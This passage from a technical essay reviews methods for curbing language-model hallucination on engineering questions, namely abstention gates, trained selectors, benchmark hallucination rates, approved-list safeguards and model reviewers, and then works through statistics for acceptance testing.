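*S* measures missing support, so higher is worse, and the gate blocks anything above 0.55. Hintsanen tested both methods on 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, with the fourth row worked out from the published totals:

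| Number of questions out of 10 | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, and answered correctly | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Sources conflict, but the model answered | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Related text without the answer, but the model answered | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Text empty or without the answer, but the model answered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt demanded a confident answer, and the model complied | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

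The instruction eliminated every unsupported answer, but also one good one. The gate withheld no good answers but let through half of the unsupported ones, mostly where the sources conflicted. In those cases the model kept to one source, so its answers were consistent and their words appeared in the text.

The same thing could happen with two revisions of a datasheet. If a search returns both the 2008 and the current NE555 datasheets, a model might give the old thermal resistance of 97°C per watt every time. All three signals would look good, so the gate would pass a superseded value. A useful rule for engineers would compare the values in the retrieved documents and report both with their revisions.

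The gate doesn't require evidence either. An answer with no supporting text has a *C* of 0 but still passes if *A* and *P* add up to at least 1.35. A model that always gives 18 V, however the question is worded, would have an *S* of 0.33.

In a second test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 general questions with no documents and counted any answer as a failure, even a true one. The gate blocked between 98 and 100 answers for each model, probably because free-form sentences vary from one attempt to the next, which made *A* and *P* low. A short numeric rating has much less room to vary, so this result need not contradict the earlier one.

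A gate is still useful when a model doesn't reliably follow instructions, because software can enforce the rule. In the no-document test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini followed the instruction to abstain on all 100 questions, but the older GPT-3.5-turbo followed it on only 62.

All three models are now old, and with only ten questions of each kind, the evidence that the instruction makes models decline answerable questions is a single withheld answer. In the much larger SearchFireSafety test, GPT-4o had a similar instruction but still answered 28% of the questions with a missing provision and declined 13% of those with nothing missing.

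### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can also train a model to abstain, or leave it unchanged and train something else to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B, an open model, on short factual questions without documents. The main tests required 65% and 85% confidence, equivalent to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7.

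The filters start with the model's own opinion. After the model has answered, a second prompt asks whether the answer is true or false. The software subtracts the model's score for "False" from its score for "True" to get *z*, and converts this into a probability:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(α*z* + β))

With α at 1 and β at 0, this is the model's uncorrected confidence. The researchers corrected it by fitting α and β to 500 questions with known answers. If the fit gave an α of 0.3 and a β of −0.5, for example, a *z* of 4 would mean 67% confidence instead of 98%. The answer would pass the 65% threshold but not the 85% one.

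This correction can't change which answers the model is more confident about, because a higher *z* still means a higher *p*. So Terven and colleagues also trained a selector, a small add-on to the model, on 8,000 examples of right and wrong answers. They corrected the selector's confidence in the same way.

On 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the averages over the two thresholds work out as follows:

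| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no filter | 45.3 | 34.1 |
| Best of four trained versions of the model | 21.5 | 6.1 |
| Filter using the model's uncorrected confidence | 45.7 | 25.3 |
| Filter using its corrected confidence | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| Trained selector, corrected | 26.4 | 4.5 |

Correcting the model's confidence removed most of the wrong answers but also about two-thirds of the right ones. At the 85% threshold, the filter using corrected confidence released only two of 2,000 answers. The selector gave almost 11 more right answers per 100 questions with no increase in wrong ones. Compared with the uncorrected filter, which judged the same answers, the selector still withheld 19 more right answers and 21 more wrong ones.

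The selector did better because it distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Given one of each, it ranked the right answer higher 85% of the time, compared with 78% for the model's own confidence. Fitting the simple correction to the selector's 8,000 training examples gave no such improvement, so the gain didn't come just from having more known answers.

#### Why training the model gave unclear results

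Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the trained versions, with a reward of 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They ran each of four variants three times, but the differences between variants changed direction from run to run, so the study can't show which training choices help. These results don't rule the approach out, because similar rewards reduced wrong answers in an earlier study, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*.

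The training method can fail to teach the model when to decline. It samples several responses to a question and compares each reward with the average of the others. If every response is an answer, a right one earns 1 point more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold, so the penalty cancels out. The penalty affects what the model learns only when some of the sampled responses decline. Terven and colleagues point this out but don't claim that it caused the mixed results.

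Training the model also took a lot of compute time. The twelve runs took almost 24 hours on one machine, and the three selector runs took less than two hours.

#### A rule that fails on new questions

The selector did badly on 500 questions from a different collection, NQ-Open. It gave about 5 right answers and 4 wrong ones per 100 questions, and its average score was below zero. At the 85% threshold, only 66% of the answers it released were right. The researchers had corrected its confidence on TriviaQA, and the correction didn't carry over to NQ-Open.

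Automatic marking somewhat overstated the number of errors because it compared answers with a list of accepted wordings. A human review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that had been marked wrong. Those responses weren't a random sample, so that proportion can't be applied to the whole test. Correcting the marks barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA, and its score on NQ-Open remained slightly negative.

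A company could train a similar selector on questions about its own datasheets, but would have to retest it for every new kind of component. The company would also need an open model or a service that reveals token scores. It would not need access to the model's internal activity, which the commit-abstain rule relies on.

### How often current models guess

The best current measure of guessing covers general knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of 3,000 questions that models answer without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

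wrong answers/(wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out right answers. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right, and declined or partially answered the rest. It doesn't mean that half of all its answers are wrong.

In November 2026, the company's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

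The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is the rate *h* times the number of questions the model didn't get right, which depends on its accuracy, *a*. Where Artificial Analysis gives only the net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the accuracy is *a* = (net score + *h*)/(1 + *h*). For Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, that is (0.54 + 0.11)/(1 + 0.11), or about 59%.

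| | Hallucination rate | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 69% | 68 | 22 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | not available | at least 19, if no more than 68 are right |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 59 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | at most about 48 | 2 to 4 |

Claude Fable 5.1's rate is calculated from its accuracy and its net score of 46. An accuracy figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is hard to find, so its entry in the table is based on the assumption that its accuracy is no higher than that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy can't be much above 48%, because otherwise its net score would have been among the top three.

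Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Which model is better depends on *L*. Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more right and 17 more wrong, so Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, as it would for all but a few engineering questions.

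None of these models could safely supply a rating from memory when the threshold is 99%, at least on questions as hard as these. Not counting partial answers, about 93% of Gemini 4 Carbon's attempted answers were right. For Gemini 4 Argon the figure is at most about 96%, and it failed to give a full answer to at least half of the questions.

#### Comparing hallucination rates over time

A change in the hallucination rate can mislead, because the rate can rise even if the model gives no more wrong answers. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and declined questions. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. If a new version correctly answers 30 of the declined questions and changes nothing else, its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%, although it gives more correct answers and no more wrong ones.

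Real models can also improve their net score while guessing more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Claude Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The article attributes the higher hallucination rate to the model answering more often when uncertain.

OpenAI's models seem to guess less than they did. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured GPT-5.5's accuracy at 57%, the highest at the time, and its hallucination rate at 86%. This means that GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 86% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 37 of every 100 questions asked. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate was 59%, but the comparison is only approximate because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

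Developers now have some reason to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this benchmark 10% of the weight in the company's main index, and a low hallucination rate another 5%.

#### What the benchmark shows about engineering

AA-Omniscience groups engineering with science and mathematics and puts software engineering in a separate category. Artificial Analysis shows each category's net scores in a colour-coded chart. The chart compares models within a category but gives no hallucination rate for engineering.

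The published categories also don't show how many questions, if any, concern component ratings or clauses of standards. Models might guess more on those questions than on general knowledge, because datasheets for similar parts suggest a plausible value for an obscure one. Or they might decline more, if they detect how little information they have about the part.

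## Choosing a method and checking an answer before use

Engineers can combine documents, tools and abstention, so they need to know how much each one adds. No study has tested all three on the same questions about ratings, which would give the best evidence. The closest studies compare a few methods on related tasks.

### Comparing methods on the same questions

#### Keeping a model to an approved list

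Menxhiqi and Marinova (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation*, studied a platform that recommends software for designing electronics, such as circuit-board editors. The platform's database contains 82 approved programs. They tested three safeguards:

- **Records:** the prompt includes database records about relevant programs.
- **Names:** the prompt lists all 82 names and tells the model to recommend nothing else.
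- **Form:** the model has to answer in a fixed format with a field for each program's name.

They sent 6,912 requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, covering two generations from each company. For the models without extra reasoning, these are the average shares of recommended programs that weren't on the list:

| Safeguards | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 66.7% |
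| Records | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| Names | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Form | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Records and names | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| All three | 6.8% | 7.5% |

The list of names accounts for most of the improvement, and extra reasoning didn't help. Used alone, the form increased fabrication. Menxhiqi and Marinova suspect that a required field pushes the model to fill it in, though they didn't test a form that allowed blanks. Part of the increase may also come from their software, which found names more reliably in forms than in ordinary text and sometimes counted labels such as "Practical Tips" as programs. A form for ratings should still include a "not found" option, since adding one takes little effort.

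Menxhiqi and Marinova count any program outside the database as a hallucination, even a real one. They looked up the 197 most common names that weren't in the database. About 59% of the mentions referred to real programs, such as LTspice, 23% nearly matched approved names, 18% were generic labels, and none were invented. The results therefore show how to keep a model to a company's approved parts, but not how to stop it from inventing part numbers.

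Even with all three safeguards, many responses included at least one unapproved program. The share is 35 to 63% in the paper's summary but 25 to 96% in its detailed results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the highest shares, partly because it named 19 programs per response. A company could catch nearly all the unapproved programs by checking each name against the approved list after the model answers, which is how the researchers counted them.

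#### Combining retrieval with self-checking

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2026) describes a system in which a model checks its own drafts. The model turns each claim in a draft into a question and answers it from retrieved documents. If its confidence is low, the system searches again. The library included design files, materials data and 15,000 engineering papers.

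| Method | Precision | Recall | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking from memory | 0.36 | 0.38 | 55.9 |
| Retrieval only | 0.40 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.50 | 71.4 |

FActScore is roughly the percentage of an answer's claims that a reference source supports, so more than a quarter of the claims lacked support even with both methods. The paper's main result, a 28% improvement, applies only to the comparison with self-checking from memory. The improvement over retrieval alone is 17%, which is more relevant to an engineer who already supplies the datasheet.

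The evidence is fairly weak. Joseph doesn't report how many questions the main test contained. Five mechanical engineers rated the combined method's factual accuracy at 4.6 out of 5, against 3.8 for self-checking from memory, but they didn't rate retrieval alone. The paper first appeared at a 2025 conference and tested versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2, which are much older than the models engineers use now.

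Joseph also attributes 8% of the combined method's mistakes to outdated standards in the library. Checking a draft against one of these standards can't show that the standard is outdated.

#### Calling an official calculator

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, asked language models how much lighting power ASHRAE's 2022 energy standard allows in a 500-square-metre bank. Without a calculation tool, different models gave 5,500, 7,585, 5,400 and 3,019 W. The answer depended on which table the model used, and the larger models often used one from an appendix on rating a building's performance instead of the table of design limits.

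The researchers then let a model call COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's software for checking buildings against energy codes. With the tool, the answer was always 3,019 W, which they consider correct. The highest answer without the tool was two and a half times as much, and it came from a real table in the right standard.

This comparison uses only one question, so it gives no accuracy rate for either method. A program that repeats the same calculation will also repeat any mistake in it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their system could make errors because it converts units exactly, while the standard's metric and inch-pound versions round some limits differently. For example, one limit is 2,300 square metres in the metric version and 25,000 square feet in the inch-pound version, so a building of 2,310 square metres (about 24,865 square feet) exceeds only the metric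 limit.

COMcheck also covers only the rules its developers have programmed. For anything else, an engineer has to consult the text of the standard.

### Matching the method to the question

These results and those in earlier sections suggest a different method for each type of question:

| Question | Method | Reason | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Exact lookup in the issuer's catalogue or an approved list | Software can check a name without interpreting it | The identifier is real but belongs to the wrong part |
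| Rating | The whole datasheet in the prompt, or tools to open it if it is too long | The model can see the conditions and variants next to the value | The model picks a neighbouring row or the absolute maximum |
| Tabulated requirement | The whole table, with its notes and every provision it refers to | A single passage may leave out an exception | The model uses the wrong table, or a linked provision is missing |
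| Calculated value | The model finds the inputs, and code or an official calculator does the arithmetic | The same inputs always give the same result | An input or unit is wrong |
| Current edition | The issuer's own list, checked on the day | Model weights and document libraries go out of date | The list is incomplete, or the project requires an older edition |

Recall from weights isn't in the table because it suits only questions where a mistake would do very little harm, such as which company makes a part. If the recommended source isn't available, the model should decline to answer.

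Tabulated requirements are the hardest to retrieve. Their meaning can depend on section headings, figures, captions and linked provisions, according to *GEMS-RAG* (2026), a paper on searching engineering standards.

For standards, the newest edition isn't always the right one, because a local building code or a contract may require an older one.

### Checking an answer in five steps

An engineer who already has an answer can check it in this order:

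1. **Identifier.** Look up the part number or standard on the issuer's website. If it doesn't exist there, stop.
2. **Source text.** Open the document that should contain the value and find the quoted passage. Read the whole line and the title of its table.
3. **Unit, condition and variant.** Compare all three with what the design needs.
4. **Edition.** Check that the document is the issuer's current revision, or the one the project requires.
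5. **Plausibility.** Use the value in a simple calculation and see if the result makes sense.

The second and third steps matter most for models that search the web. In HalluHard, most of the sources these models cited were real, but they often didn't support the claims they were cited for.

#### A supply voltage that fails the check

Suppose an engineer using an LM358, a common amplifier chip, asks a model for the highest supply voltage to design for. The model answers 36 V and quotes "Wide supply range of 3V to 36V" from the chip's datasheet, Texas Instruments' *Industry-Standard Dual Operational Amplifiers*.

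The identifier passes because the datasheet covers the LM358. Before ordering, the engineer would also need to check the full order code. In a January 2026 list, Texas Instruments marks one code for the related LM258 chip, LM258DRG3, as obsolete and another, LM258DRG4, as active.

The source text also passes, because a software search for the quoted words would find an exact match on the datasheet's first page. But the line continues with "(B, BA versions)", which the model left out.

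The answer fails on the variant:

| | Recommended supply voltage | Absolute maximum |
|---|---|---|
| LM358 | 3 to 30 V | 32 V |
| LM358B | 3 to 36 V | 40 V |

The correct supply voltage limit for a plain LM358 is 30 V. A 36 V supply would exceed even the chip's absolute maximum and could destroy it. The 30 V limit applies only when the surrounding air is between 0 and 70°C, so an engineer designing for a cold outdoor site would need a different chip.

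The corrected value still has to pass the remaining steps, including a check of the datasheet's edition. The engineer used revision AB, from October 2024, which is the one listed on Texas Instruments' product page. A distributor's website still has revision U, which gives a supply range of "3 V to 32 V" on its first page (Texas Instruments, 2017). An engineer who relied on that line would have designed for the chip's absolute maximum.

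To check plausibility, the engineer can estimate how hot the chip gets. At 30 V with no load, each of its two amplifiers draws at most 1 mA, so the chip dissipates at most 30 V × 0.002 A = 0.06 W. The standard small package has a thermal resistance of 124.7°C per watt, so the chip's temperature rises by about 7.5°C. In air at 70°C, the chip would reach about 78°C, far below its limit of 150°C.

This calculation would not have caught the original mistake, because the same current at 36 V gives a rise of only 9°C. A better test is whether the recommended voltage exceeds the absolute maximum, which 36 V does. Plausibility checks work best on large errors, such as a misplaced decimal point. They could miss an error like the bank's 7,585 W, which is about 15 W per square metre and doesn't look absurd.

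### Using one model to check another

A company with thousands of answers might want a second model to do this checking. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this for the fourth step, checking the edition. It used RFCs, the documents that define many internet standards, because their publisher keeps an exact record of which RFC replaced which.

Four models each reviewed answers that cited an RFC as current on a given date. In 48 of the answers, a newer RFC had already replaced the cited one. The researchers gave the models the title, date and abstract of both RFCs, but removed sentences that mentioned the replacement. In most versions of the test, they also included the cited RFC's status in the record.

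When the record was correct, every model caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48.

Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as in force. These are the numbers of outdated citations that the models caught, out of those 24:

| Reviewer | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled unverified | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
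|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four models did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. They usually passed the outdated citation without comment, so a reader of the review would have seen no sign of a problem. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true but hardly helped. The models also caught fewer outdated citations when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, although the two halves overlapped.

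With a warning that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma caught most of the errors it had stopped catching. The warning also brought back false alarms. Another 48 answers cited an older RFC that a newer one had amended but not replaced, so these citations were fine. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 when it had only the documents, none when it also had the "in force" record, and 8 when the warning was added.

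#### Keeping the lookup separate

These results suggest running the lookup in ordinary software and giving the model only the documents. An answer would then need to pass both checks. The study didn't test this arrangement, but its published counts show how many of the 48 outdated citations it would have caught with the incomplete record:

| Reviewer | Model given the record | Lookup and model separately |
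|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 | 41 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 | 37 |

The drawback would be false alarms on 6 to 9 of the 48 amended documents, depending on the model. A person can resolve each one on the publisher's website in a minute or two.

Outdated citations to engineering standards could be harder to catch than those to RFCs. A new RFC often repeats much of the old one's title and abstract, and the models seem to have used that resemblance as a clue. Where the title had changed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 outdated citations and Gemma caught only 2. The study also covers only whole documents that have a successor. It doesn't test whether a model can tell that a single clause has changed, and a reviewer that compares two documents couldn't detect a withdrawal like that of ASTM C921, which has no replacement.

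Two models given the same faulty table can produce the same wrong value, so the reviewer should open the original document. Software should handle any check that requires only a lookup.

### An acceptance test

The test suggested earlier for safety ratings, which requires about 300 released answers with no mistakes, also works for a whole system of documents, tools and checks. A short formula gives the number of answers needed for other error rates.

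Suppose the system's true error rate is *p*. The chance that it gives *n* independent answers without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. They state the rule for *n* above 30.

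| Independent answers, all correct | Highest error rate the test supports |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A test of 300 answers that finds no errors therefore supports a claim that at most 1% are wrong, which matches the 99% threshold for a safety rating. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the exact formula and gets 299 for tests of harmful output.

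The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. Even a good system can fail the test, since one that averages one mistake in every 500 answers has only a 55% chance of getting through 300 without one. A company can allow for this by planning a longer test, with about 470 answers if it will accept one mistake or 630 if it will accept two.

A team has to choose the length of a test in advance. If it plans for 300 answers, finds one mistake and then extends the test to 470, a system with a 1% error rate gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from about 5% to 7.5%.

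#### Why repeated runs don't count

Asking 30 questions ten times each is a poor way to reach 300. A model that misreads a table once will probably misread it again, and if it gets an easy question right, nine more correct answers add almost no information.

Suppose a system always gets the same 5% of possible questions wrong and the rest right. A random set of 30 questions has a 21% chance of including none of the ones it gets wrong, since 0.95³⁰ is about 0.21. Asking each question ten times doesn't change that chance. With 300 different questions, the chance falls to less than one in a million.

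Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if repeated answers are independent and 1 if they are always equally right or wrong. If each question has *m* answers, those answers are worth only this many independent ones:

*m*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between answers, ρ, is 0.5, ten answers are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. However many times the engineer repeats the question, that number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

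*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by a model typically carried as much information as one to two independent ratings. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery by chatbots, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Although the correlation between responses to the same prompt (ρ) was only 0.171, the full set carried only as much information as 1,716 independent responses.

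An acceptance test with no errors gives no way to estimate ρ, because the answers don't vary in correctness. The safe choice is to count questions instead of runs. Thirty questions asked ten times each then support a limit of about 10% on the error rate, not 1%. For the same reason, Ye and Lin's 11% limit on false alarms is based on 25 claims, not 207 runs.

Repeated runs still help find unstable answers. If any run gives a wrong answer, the question should count as a failure.

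Different questions can also fail for the same reason. If 300 questions come from three datasheets, a single parsing fault could affect a hundred of them. The test should therefore draw on many documents, in roughly the mix that engineers will use, including ones with long tables and ones that cover obscure components or products with several variants.

The result also applies only to the system that the company tested. When Menxhiqi and Marinova replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 and kept all three safeguards, the share of unapproved programs rose from 11.3% to 13.3%. A system therefore needs a new test whenever its model, prompt or document parser changes, preferably with questions that nobody used to tune it.
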